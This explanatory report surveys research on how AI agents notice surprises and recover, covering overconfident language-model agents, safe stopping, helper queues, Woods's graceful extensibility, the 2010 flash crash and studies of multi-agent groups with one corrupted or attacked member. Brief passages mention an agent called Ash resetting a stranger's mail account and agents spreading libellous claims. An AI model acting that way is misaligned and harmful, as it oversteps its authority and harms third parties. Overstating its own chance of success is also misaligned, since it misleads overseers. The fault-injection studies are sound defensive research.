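People who took *NovPhy* (2023), a test of physical reasoning, usually noticed a change in the first level where it appeared. In some scenarios, those who noticed later also adapted less well.

Monopoly suits this kind of detection because its rules fix what each move should do, so an unexplained $27 proves that something has changed, whereas a lift that takes four minutes instead of two proves very little. Thai and colleagues acknowledge that their agent has no explicit model of its opponents' strategies that it could use to detect changes in their behaviour. They see the most room for improvement in predicting other agents. A similar agent in the hospital might spot a new lift rule at once but miss that the nurses had stopped looking at junctions.

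### Missed novelty and false alarms

When the evidence is uncertain, engineers must choose how large a discrepancy counts as a surprise. A lower threshold catches more real changes but raises more false alarms.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the agent detected the change and had not raised a false alarm beforehand, which penalised false alarms heavily. If the change came in game 50, a detector that never missed a change but had a 1% chance of a false alarm in each ordinary game would still fail about two trials in five. Its chance of getting through the first 49 games without a false alarm would be 0.99⁴⁹, or about 61%.

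False alarms are a bigger problem in ordinary work, where surprises are much rarer. If the hospital robot's plan stops fitting the situation once in 1,000 deliveries, a detector that catches 95% of these cases and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other deliveries will produce about 20 false alarms for each real one. Staff may soon stop hurrying to respond. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but leave the robot waiting longer in a crowd.

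An agent can start with a response that takes little time. For example, a robot that notices a small discrepancy can move to the wall, losing only a few seconds if nothing is wrong, and call the porters only if it has stronger evidence.

### A broken tool on a simulated space station

In *Evaluating Task-General Resilience Mechanisms in a Multi-Robot Team Task*, Staley and Scheutz tested noticing and recovery together. Two simulated robots looked after a space station whose fuel tubes began to fail at random. The robots could repair a failing tube but not a broken one, and the station had to land once 15 tubes had broken.

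Researchers broke one robot's welding tool and gave the robot no sensor that could detect the fault. One version of the robot kept trying to repair the same tube. The other compared each repair with its expected result. After a few failures, it treated the problem as systematic rather than bad luck and switched its role from repairing to scanning for damage, which helped its partner choose where to go.

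Over 17 trials, teams repaired an average of 7.58 tubes when the damaged robot carried on as before and 9.35 when it changed its role, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = .0027). Teams with two working robots always reached 18 repairs, which ended the trial, so changing roles recovered at most 17% of the loss.

The robot only had to detect that its repairs no longer worked, without identifying what had broken, so the same check would work for a bent tool or a new type of tube. But the programmers had written the scanning role in advance, and a damaged robot without a useful second role would have had nothing to switch to.

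The number of failures the robot waits for is again a tradeoff between delay and false alarms. If a working tool fails once in ten attempts, a robot that gives up after one failure will often give up needlessly. The tool would fail three times in a row by chance only once in 1,000 sets of three attempts, but other tubes may break while the robot keeps trying.

### Do language-model agents know when they are failing?

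A language-model agent can estimate its chance of success, so its developers could program it to stop or ask for help when that estimate gets too low. This works only if the estimate falls when the agent is likely to fail.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. In one experiment, they gave ten models software problems that required many steps and asked them after each step to estimate their chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so.

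Another experiment offered the models nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct program and costing $1 for a wrong one. The researchers chose the contracts so that a model could complete half of them on average. A model that estimates a 70% chance of success on every contract will reasonably accept them all, but earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 did roughly this. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, although it hardly got better at telling which ones it could complete. The models made reasonable decisions from bad estimates, so a rule such as "ask for help if your chance of success is below 50%" would often fail because the agent's estimate stayed above 50%.

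Agents can be overconfident even after they finish a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent predicted success on 77% of tasks and succeeded on 22%. Asking agents to look for bugs in the finished work tended to give the most accurate estimates, but even those estimates were too high.

Developers can also train agents to give better estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent when its stated confidence matches the outcome. In simulated text environments, the agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, and it succeeded as often as before. But it did not learn to tell which attempts at the same task would fail.

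*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that programs for predicting agents' failures may simply recognise hard tasks, a limitation that matters a great deal for recovery. Suppose an agent fails 90% of its attempts at one task and 10% at another, and makes equally many attempts at each. A program given only the name of the task, and nothing about what the agent did, can compare a failed attempt with a successful one and identify the failure 90% of the time, if it picks at random when both come from the same task.

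Such a program could help a manager decide which jobs to give an agent. It would not help in the fire drill, because delivering a sample to the third floor is normally easy. An unanticipated combination of circumstances often makes an agent fail at an easy task, and there is still only weak evidence that language-model agents can recognise this while it happens. Much of that evidence comes from small or older models, so stronger ones may do better.

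### When stopping is not safe

When an agent notices a problem, stopping seems a natural fallback because it gives the agent or a person time to think. Some tests reward stopping. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a SAIL-ON score that gives an agent one point for completing its mission, half a point for detecting a novelty and aborting the mission, and nothing for failing.

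Aborting deserves half a point only if it leaves things reasonably safe. That depends on where the hospital robot stops, and it can depend on when a software agent stops. If the software agent cancels a traveller's old flight and stops before booking the new one, she has no flight. It should either book the new flight or, if the airline allows it, restore the old one.

Engineers need to decide where an agent may stop as well as when. German law for driverless vehicles, in force since July 2021, describes a state of minimal risk in which the vehicle stands still in a safe place with its hazard lights on. A human supervisor, who may be elsewhere, decides what happens next. Reaching a safe place may be difficult if a fault affects the vehicle's steering or the street is full.

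Before each step, an agent can check that it will still be able to stop safely afterward. The hospital robot could stay out of the lobby until a lift has arrived, and the travel agent could reserve the new seat before cancelling the old one. These precautions make both agents a little slower when nothing goes wrong.

### Ten helpers and 600 requests

Asking a person for help is a good fallback because people can often understand a situation that the agent cannot. But many agents may need help at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut.

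Suppose a company has ten helpers who each need two minutes per request, so together they can answer 300 an hour. If 600 requests arrive at once, the helpers need two hours to clear them, and the average wait is about an hour.

This assumes that no other requests arrive. If the usual 240 an hour keep coming, the helpers can handle only 60 extra requests an hour, so the backlog lasts ten hours. If the new requests are also harder and the average time rises to three minutes, the helpers can answer only 200 an hour, and the queue grows until demand falls.

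Ten more helpers would cut the ten hours to one hour and 40 minutes. On ordinary days, though, the 20 helpers would be idle 60% of the time. The company has some cheaper options:

- **Answer urgent requests first.** If 60 of the 600 are urgent, ten helpers can deal with those in 12 minutes.
- **Answer similar requests together.** A single message about a closed road might help 400 vehicles, but it could be wrong for a few of them.
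- **Give each agent a second fallback.** A robot that gets no reply within five minutes could move to an agreed waiting place and hand urgent samples to whoever is nearby.

The second fallback must not depend on the same helpers as the first. Trials in which nobody answers are also worth running, because an agent that always gets a quick reply will never use the second fallback during testing.

### Going back to normal work

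An agent can return to its old plan too soon. If the hospital robot starts booking lifts again as soon as the alarm stops, it may join the same crowd as before. A lift arriving after a booking is a better sign that the old plan works again. The robot also needs to check what happened to its unfinished work, since a porter may already have delivered a sample that is still on its list.

The cause of the trouble matters more here than it did at the start. Staley and Scheutz's robot was right to give up repairs for good because its tool stayed broken. After a temporary fault, giving up for good would leave a working tool unused, so the robot would need to try a repair occasionally, but not so often that it spent its time on repairs that fail. Recovery scores can include the time this takes, but they can't be used to decide when an agent should try again.

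### Woods's theory of graceful extensibility

The ten helpers are a simple case of a general problem that David Woods addresses in his theory of graceful extensibility. In *Expect the Unexpected*, Honig and Oron-Gilad apply the theory to robots that assist people. The theory treats a system as a network of units, such as people, teams and machines. At any moment, each unit has a limited range of ways to respond to new demands, which Woods calls its capacity for manoeuvre. A unit that has used up this capacity is saturated.

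A unit near saturation can be in much more danger than it appears to be during ordinary work. Suppose ten helpers can answer 300 requests an hour. If 240 arrive every hour, the helpers can clear a backlog of 600 extra requests in ten hours. If 290 arrive every hour, they still keep up on a normal day, but the same backlog takes 60 hours because they can answer only ten extra requests an hour.

The theory distinguishes a unit's capacity to handle changes its designers understand well from its ability to extend that capacity when a surprise nearly uses it up. Neighbouring units can help by sharing staff or equipment. Managers can change priorities, lift restrictions or let people on the spot act on their own initiative. To do this in time, they have to watch how much capacity each unit has left, not just whether it is still coping.

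Woods calls the willingness to lend capacity "reciprocity". A ward that sends two porters to help in the lobby falls behind with its own work, but it sends them because it trusts the others to return the favour. Targets can discourage such lending if the hospital judges each ward only by its own delays, because lending a porter then makes the ward look worse.

Honig and Oron-Gilad illustrate the theory with Maggie, an invented 85-year-old whose robot carries her shopping around a mall. When one of its sensors fails, the robot could ask a security guard to store it or call Maggie's daughter to collect them both. The daughter can help only if the robot is light enough to lift into her car, so a decision about its weight affects recovery from unrelated faults.

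They then imagine that the robot starts a fire, and use this to show three ways in which adaptation breaks down:

- **Trouble grows faster than the response.** The robot alerts an engineer, who alerts a manager, while the fire spreads.
- **Units get in one another's way.** The robot leads people to an exit so slowly that it blocks others.
- **A unit keeps using an outdated plan.** The robot runs its usual diagnostic program and ignores the fire.

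Customers may also flood the call centre with questions, so Maggie cannot get through to explain what happened.

The theory explains why spare staff and equipment can be valuable even if they look wasteful on an ordinary day. But capacity for an unknown surprise is hard to measure. It is harder for a manager to count the ways a robot might respond to something nobody has described than to count helpers and requests. Honig and Oron-Gilad note that units also have a limited view of their own capacity, and the language models' overconfidence is an example of this.

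The evidence comes mainly from studies of people who work in mission control, work in emergency medicine or run large websites. Woods calls catching such surprises a fundamentally human capability. He also warns that initiative without direction leaves units working against one another. Ash, a language-model agent, showed a lot of initiative when it reset its mail account for a stranger. How much freedom software agents should have when something surprises them is therefore an open question, and Honig and Oron-Gilad's example does not test it.

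### Preparing for what nobody predicted

Marron and colleagues argue that an agent can be prepared for an event that nobody has predicted, because the right response often doesn't depend on the details of the event. In Japan in 2011, drivers who saw a tsunami wave ahead turned round and drove away. They needed only to recognise danger and know how to get away from it, and some probably copied the cars in front.

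Marron and colleagues compare an autonomous system with the law's reasonable person, a standard much like that of the careful and competent driver. They think autonomous systems should also respond properly the first time, because a later update comes too late for the people who were there.

They propose rules that use broad concepts, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Engineers separately define what counts as not understanding and what slowing down means. It may mean driving more slowly on a motorway or stopping at once in a factory. The table applies some of their other principles to the fire drill and compares them with evidence from experiments and incidents.

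| Principle | The robot in the drill | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect on its own history | It recognises that three bookings have brought no lift | Staley and Scheutz's robot did this with failed repairs |
| Probe the unfamiliar | It tries another lift | Thai and colleagues' agent missed rules it never tried out, which suggests a need for probing |
| Prepare alternatives | It hands urgent samples to a porter | Switching roles helped the robots on the space station |
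| Copy others | It moves away from the lifts as the visitors do | None in these studies |
| Ask for help | It calls the porters' desk | Waymo's confirmation checks worked in small power cuts but not in a large one |
| Negotiate | It asks visitors to let it through | Language-model agents did poorly in the 2024 Concordia contest |

Marron and colleagues based their list on discussions with scientists and other professionals and on a workshop with students. They did not test it. Each idea is sensible on its own, but the ideas can conflict. A robot that copied the visitors all the way would follow them to stairs it cannot use, and one that probed every lift might get in more people's way than if it stood still.

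A robot following the broad rules must also recognise when they apply, which is much of the difficulty. The rule "Slow down when you cannot understand what is happening" would not have helped the robot if it had mistaken the evacuees for ordinary visitors. The comparison with a reasonable person gives a good standard for what a robot ought to do, but people's ability to meet that standard is not evidence that a robot can.

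*Counterfactual learning in enhancing resilience in autonomous agent systems* (2023) proposes that agents prepare by asking "what if" questions about their experience. This, too, is still only a proposal. After a late lift, the robot could work out what it would have done if no lift had come. That might well have prepared it for the drill, but would be less likely to prepare it for foil balloons, because a robot can ask only about things it can represent.

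### Negotiation in road traffic

A more serious objection, from research on road traffic, is that people resolve many surprises together, by reading one another's intentions and negotiating, and machines lack much of this ability. An agent with a good list of responses could still fail, because the right response depends on what others will accept.

Suppose the traffic lights fail at a busy junction. The main road has priority, so drivers on the side road could wait for an hour. But one of them edges forward and looks at an approaching driver, who slows down. Several cars follow her across until somebody on the main road decides it is his turn. No rule sets how many may cross. The drivers rely on a shared sense of what is fair and when it is reasonable to bend a rule.

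An automated car can also edge forward or flash its lights, but choosing the right moment and understanding the response are harder. People may also take advantage of a car that always brakes, as visitors did with the hospital robot, and they may feel less need to be polite when nobody is on board.

Marron and colleagues include negotiation and the communication of intentions in their list of principles, but several of their other principles depend on the same ability. To ask for help, a robot has to choose someone who is free and make clear what it needs. It also has to know why others are moving before it can sensibly copy them.

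Waymo's cars got across many dark junctions during the power cut, so the objection is too strong if it means that machines cannot cope at all. A machine also does not have to negotiate as well as a person if people nearby can easily help it. In one driving-simulator prototype, a person in an automated car can point out a vehicle that is about to cut in, so that the car slows down early. A delivery robot could have a handle that lets any passer-by steer it out of the way.

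A passer-by may not help a robot because she is in a hurry, afraid of breaking it or unwilling to do unpaid work for the company that owns it. In an evacuation, she should be leaving the building instead. Designers cannot count on someone being there to move a robot, even if they make it easy to move.

Researchers could test how much the missing ability matters by switching off the traffic lights at a junction on a test track and varying the share of automated cars from none to all. The drivers should already be used to automated cars. The researchers would measure how long the queue takes to clear, how many near misses occur and how often a person has to intervene. If mixed traffic cleared as quickly and safely as human traffic, with few interventions, the objection would be much weaker.

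## Does a group of robust agents make a robust system?

A group of robust agents does not necessarily make a robust system. A hospital could buy robots that each notice a failed plan, stop in a safe place and ask for help, and its delivery service could still break down. A group can fail if its agents share a weakness, if their sensible responses trigger one another, or if they pass on errors as facts. Testing one agent at a time would miss all of these problems.

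### Five agents that vote

Suppose five agents answer the same question, each is wrong 5% of the time, and the group gives the majority's answer. If their errors are independent, the group is wrong only when at least three agents err at once:

1. Exactly three err with a probability of 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.113%.
2. Exactly four err with a probability of 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 ≈ 0.003%.
3. All five err with a probability of 0.05⁵, which is negligible.

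If five agents each err on 5% of questions, independently of one another, and the group answers by majority vote, the group errs on about 0.12% of questions, about 43 times less often than any one agent. But if all five err on the same questions, the group still errs 5% of the time, and the other four agents add expense without reducing errors.

Even a small overlap in the agents' errors can make a majority vote much less reliable. Suppose one question in 100 fools all five agents, and their other errors are independent. Each agent is still wrong 5% of the time, but the majority is now wrong about 1.1% of the time, nine times as often as with fully independent errors. Adding more agents of the same kind would never bring the figure below 1%.

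Engineers can detect the overlap by comparing which questions the agents get wrong. Two agents that each miss 50 of 1,000 questions would have two or three misses in common if their errors were independent, and about 12 in the example with shared errors.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, note that most groups of language-model agents run every agent on the same model. This is an obvious source of shared errors. In one of their examples, an agent spotted a bug in another agent's program, but approved the faulty line when a comment said the bug had been corrected. Assigning an agent to test another's work does little good if the same comment misleads both. Comments of this kind could mislead all six systems in the study.

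### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

Feedback between agents can also cause trouble, even when the agents have different weaknesses and follow reasonable rules. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down more than 4% from the previous day's close, fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by staff of the SEC and another US financial regulator.

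A large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Among the first buyers were high-frequency traders, who use programs to trade very quickly and try not to hold much at any time. *The Flash Crash*, an academic study, quotes the regulators' finding that other buyers absorbed some of the early sales, including investors who bought futures and sold shares. Their share sales carried the pressure over to the stock market.

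The high-frequency traders soon wanted to get rid of what they had bought, and sold much of it to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but together they bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to the regulators' report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This raised the trading volume, which the investor's program was tied to. The finance researcher Kyle explains in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that the program therefore sold faster, which probably pushed the price down further for a time.

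To illustrate how strong this effect can be, suppose other people trade 20,000 contracts a minute and the program sells 9% of the total.

| Times each contract sold by the program changes hands | Contracts the program sells per minute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 3,300 |
| 9 | 9,500 |

The program follows the same rule throughout, yet it sells almost five times as fast in the last row as in the first.

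The rule of selling a fixed share of the volume normally keeps a large seller from swamping a quiet market, and the rule of holding few contracts limits a trader's losses. Researchers who studied the trading records found that the high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days. Testing their programs on an ordinary day would therefore have shown much the same behaviour but no crash.

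The crash is an imperfect example of sound agents failing together, because a program that sells billions of dollars' worth of contracts without regard to price is arguably badly designed. People have also proposed other causes, including deliberate manipulation. But the feedback does not depend on which cause mattered most, and a price limit in the selling program could have interrupted it.

### Cars that learned to drive among people

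Sometimes an agent's behaviour is safe only because of how the people and agents around it respond. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to drive safely among human drivers but may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which may not behave exactly as people do.

They do not describe how this might happen, but one company's car might learn that people slow down when it edges out of a side road, while another company's car might learn that people wait in the side road if it keeps up its speed. Both would do well in trials among human drivers, but if they met at a junction, each would drive as if the other would give way. Two very cautious cars could instead wait for each other.

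This is a warning about a possible failure, not a report of an observed one. Song and colleagues say such failures are hard to study because they often emerge unexpectedly and are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory. They recommend combining theory, simulation and field tests. For cars, a useful field test would increase the share of automated traffic in steps, since a car's record among human drivers becomes a weaker guide to its performance as that share grows.

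### Errors passed on as facts

Suppose the hospital's lift agent wrongly reports that a lift is out of order. One robot passes this on to the pharmacy's booking program, which tells two other robots. A fourth robot then hears the same claim from all three robots.

If a report is 19 times as likely when the lift is broken as when it works, three independent reports should multiply the odds that it is broken by 19³, or 6,859. But these reports all come from the same mistake, so together they should multiply the odds by only 19. A robot that counts messages without checking where they came from will be far too confident that the lift is broken. It will also avoid the lift, so it will never find out that the lift works. The language-model agents that shared libellous claims in the *Agents of Chaos* study had a similar problem.

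The damage an error does also depends on how the agents divide the work. Suppose five agents work in a chain, each building on the previous agent's result, and nobody corrects mistakes. If each errs 5% of the time, the final result is right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and wrong about 23% of the time. If the same five agents instead worked independently and took a majority vote, they would fail about 0.12% of the time.

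### Sifakis's three levels

Sifakis separates what a group might have to achieve into three levels of difficulty. The hospital examples are additions.

| Level | Requirement | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents do not keep one another from reaching their own goals | Two robots can pass in a corridor |
| 2 | Together, the agents also meet the goals of the whole system | Urgent samples arrive on time, and patients can still get a lift |
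| 3 | The agents work together to stay resilient as goals and conditions change | During a fire drill, the robots clear the way to the stairs and share out the urgent samples |

Self-driving cars might all reach their destinations without a collision but drive so selfishly that they cause traffic jams. Sifakis says that combining agents may have undesirable effects even if each one is correct with respect to its own goals. He considers it an open question how far engineers can turn a requirement on the whole system into requirements on each agent.

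At the third level, he describes self-healing as a sequence in which the agents detect a risk, limit the damage so that a minimal service continues, and then reorganise themselves to recover. Experiments with groups of language models have begun to test parts of this sequence by adding a faulty member and measuring how well the others still perform.

### One faulty member in six systems

Huang and colleagues tested six existing systems with two to five agents each. The systems worked on programming problems, answered arithmetic questions with hidden traps, translated text and judged which of two answers was better. All scores ran from 0 to 100. The agents used GPT-3.5 in some runs and GPT-4o in others.

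In each run, the researchers made one agent faulty without telling the others. They either rewrote its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or changed its messages directly, by default replacing a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. The table shows the average loss for three ways of organising a group.

| Structure | How the agents communicate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
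| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7 points |
| Flat | Agents exchange messages as equals | 10.5 points |
| Hierarchical | Some agents discuss the task, and a higher-level agent sees their answers | 5.5 points |

The researchers think the hierarchy did best because the higher-level agent could compare several versions of an answer. In a chain, the next agent usually sees only one. In their paper's conclusion, they report losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchy, one for each way of introducing errors. They still rank the hierarchy first but don't explain why these losses differ from the 5.5% figure.

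A more serious limitation is that the faulty agent in both hierarchical systems was one of those that proposed answers, never the one at the top. When the researchers corrupted agents that give instructions, in one linear and one flat system, the damage was greater. The linear system scored 22.0 on programming with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. A hierarchy with a faulty agent at the top might therefore score much lower than the hierarchies in the table. The comparison also covers few systems. Two of the six were tested only on programming, so the other three tasks had only one linear system and one flat one.

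The type of task mattered as much as the structure. Programming scores fell by 22.6 points on average and translation scores by 4.7, probably because one wrong line can break a program, while a translation with a slightly worse sentence is still usable. Logic errors in programs did more harm than syntax errors, which the other agents noticed more easily.

Without faults, the groups scored about five points more than a single agent. One faulty member could eliminate this advantage or make the group perform worse than a single agent.

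Some groups improved when the researchers added errors. When one agent's work contained an obvious mistake, another agent asked for a correction, and the first agent then also fixed an older mistake that nobody had noticed. This helps explain why subtle errors are more dangerous, since they don't prompt any agent to check the work again.

Huang and colleagues also tried two defences. They told every agent to challenge what it received, and they added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. In the weaker linear system, a faulty programmer lowered the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. Both defences together raised it to 75.0, recovering 96.4% of the loss. The agents evidently knew enough to correct the mistakes, but nobody had assigned them to do it.

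### Random failures in groups of ten to twenty

Huang and colleagues compared systems that differed in many ways besides structure. In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the number of agents and links fixed and looked for the best way to connect the agents. Each agent first answers a question on its own. In two further rounds, it sees the previous answers of the agents linked to it and may change its own. The majority answer after the last round becomes the system's answer. In every round, each agent has the same chance p of giving a random answer, independently of the others.

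F(p) is the group's accuracy at failure rate p. The resilience score is the average of F(p) over p from 0 to 1, divided by F(0), the accuracy without failures. The researchers estimate the average from six values of p. For example, if accuracy is 60%, 60%, 58%, 50%, 30% and 10% as p rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, the score is about 0.78.

This score measures something different from the cooperative resilience score, which follows a group's welfare through a disruption and recovery. Like other ratios to normal performance, it can make a weak group look better than it is. In one of the researchers' examples, ten agents were right on only 41% of chess problems but had a resilience of 0.81.

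In a first test, 30 randomly connected groups stayed much more accurate than a single agent as failures became more common. More agents and more links generally helped. The researchers then built ResMAS, which designs a group in two steps. A small language model, trained with a program that predicts how well a group will withstand failures, proposes the links. A stronger model then rewrites each agent's instructions, using cases in which its neighbours corrected or misled it.

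The table compares the resilience of groups with ten agents and 20 links. All the agents ran on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Method | What it improves | Mathematics | General knowledge | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Designer | Links | 0.573 | 0.498 | 0.731 |
| OPRO | Instructions | 0.718 | 0.758 | 0.652 |
| TextGrad | Instructions | 0.746 | 0.731 | 0.700 |
| GPTSwarm | Both | 0.760 | 0.739 | 0.712 |
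| ResMAS | Both | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.822 |

ResMAS had the highest score in all 27 combinations of task and group size, though its lead over the next best method ranged from 0.002 to 0.091. In chess, 10 ResMAS agents with 20 links did slightly better than 20 agents with 60 links under any rival method, so good design can replace a lot of redundancy. Dropping either the better links or the better instructions lowered the score on every task.

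The rivals were at a disadvantage because their developers had designed them for accuracy, not resilience. When Zhou and colleagues optimised ResMAS for accuracy instead, its groups became more accurate and slightly less resilient. ResMAS agents also had instructions to be wary of misleading answers from others, which prepared them well for this test. That wariness might be less useful where an agent's neighbours are usually right and the agent itself is wrong.

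### Replacing the agents that fail

*MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) lets a group of agents repair itself while it works, whereas Zhou and colleagues design the group before problems arise. Each agent has a proxy, a program that all its messages pass through. For chosen agents, the proxy also checks their work against what their roles require and requests a new version if something is wrong. If an agent keeps failing or does not reply in time, a separate manager agent replaces it with a new one and revises the description of its role.

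The researchers tested this on two sets of software projects, on GAIA's web and file tasks, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used GPT-4.1-mini and ran each test three times with four kinds of failure:

- They shut agents down at random.
- They shuffled, deleted or replaced words in agents' instructions.
- They garbled agents' outputs in the same way.
- They combined all three.

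The table shows the percentage of tasks completed under the combined failures. C+I is Huang and colleagues' pair of defences, and AgentVerse is one of the hierarchical systems in their study.

| Tasks | MA-Mesh without failures | MA-Mesh | AgentVerse | C+I | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop software | 75.3 | 65.7 | 26.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Web software | 59.7 | 49.8 | 18.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
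| GAIA | 32.7 | 24.4 | 7.7 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 67.7 | 61.5 | 22.9 | 16.3 | 20.0 |

Across all four kinds of failure, MA-Mesh's task completion rate was on average 32.5 percentage points higher than C+I's. This somewhat overstates its advantage, because MA-Mesh was already 6.7 points ahead without failures and C+I was often not the strongest rival, although Lee and colleagues call it that. With the combined failures, MA-Mesh's average lead is 44.9 points over C+I and a smaller but still large 31.5 points over AgentVerse.

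The single agent did poorly partly because of how the test was designed. The researchers made sure that every run included at least one affected agent, so a single agent was affected every time. It still beat C+I on the science questions. A group has more agents that can fail, so it needs a way to carry on without the ones that do. If five agents must all finish their work and each has a 30% chance of being shut down, the group finishes only 17% of the time.

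On web software with the combined failures, MA-Mesh's score fell from 49.8 to 17.6 without the checks on other agents' work, to 4.1 without replacement, and to zero without either. Detecting a faulty agent was of little use unless the group could also replace it. In this setting, MA-Mesh cost less than C+I ($0.17 compared with $0.20 in fees to the model's provider) and took about half the time.

However, Lee and colleagues assume that the proxies and the manager agent never fail. This is a large assumption, because every message depends on them. A hospital that relied on such a system would want to know what happens when a proxy fails.

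### Why random faults are the easiest kind

Groups cope well with random faults because random wrong answers seldom agree. Suppose five agents choose among ten options, and the most common answer wins. Three of them fail and choose at random, while the other two are right. A wrong answer wins outright only if all three faulty agents pick it, which has a probability of 0.9%. Ties are more common, but if the group breaks them at random, it is still right 88% of the time overall.

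If an attacker controls the three faulty agents and makes them give the same wrong answer, the group is wrong every time. The same happens without an attacker if the three agents run on one model and the question triggers a weakness in it. An attacker can also pick the most influential agent or choose plausible mistakes, whereas random faults can affect any agent and often produce obvious nonsense.

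The three studies cover these possibilities unevenly.

| Study | Random faults | Deliberate faults | Shared faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | No | Subtle errors from one agent | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes, independent for each agent | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Misleading instructions and outputs | Only faulty tools |

Deliberate attacks hurt MA-Mesh more than most random faults did. On desktop software, it completed 75% of tasks when there were no failures and between 52% and 64% when an attacker planted misleading instructions or outputs. C+I completed 4% to 9% under the same attacks. These attacks are a harder test than garbled words, but unlike the attacker that beat the Go program KataGo, this one did not learn from earlier attempts.

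The faulty tools come closest to a shared failure, because a replacement agent has to use the same tools. On GAIA, MA-Mesh led C+I by an average of 4.6 points with faulty tools and 20.7 points with the combined failures. The smaller lead with faulty tools may be because replacing an agent helps less when the fault lies outside it, but the two conditions also differed in severity.

None of the studies tested a mistake that all the agents were likely to make, or the kind of feedback that drove the 2010 crash. The orchard experiments come closer to such feedback, because every apple an agent picks leaves fewer for the rest.

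Mixing different models in a group should make shared mistakes less common, and Zhou and colleagues suggest studying such groups next. Lee and colleagues provide weak evidence that mixing helps. When outputs were garbled on desktop software, MA-Mesh completed 68% of tasks with all its agents and proxies running on GPT-4.1-mini, and 86% with the proxies running on Gemini 3 Flash. But Gemini 3 Flash was also chosen as a stronger reasoner, which alone may explain the gain. A clearer test would compare identical and mixed groups of equally accurate models on questions that at least one of the models reliably gets wrong.
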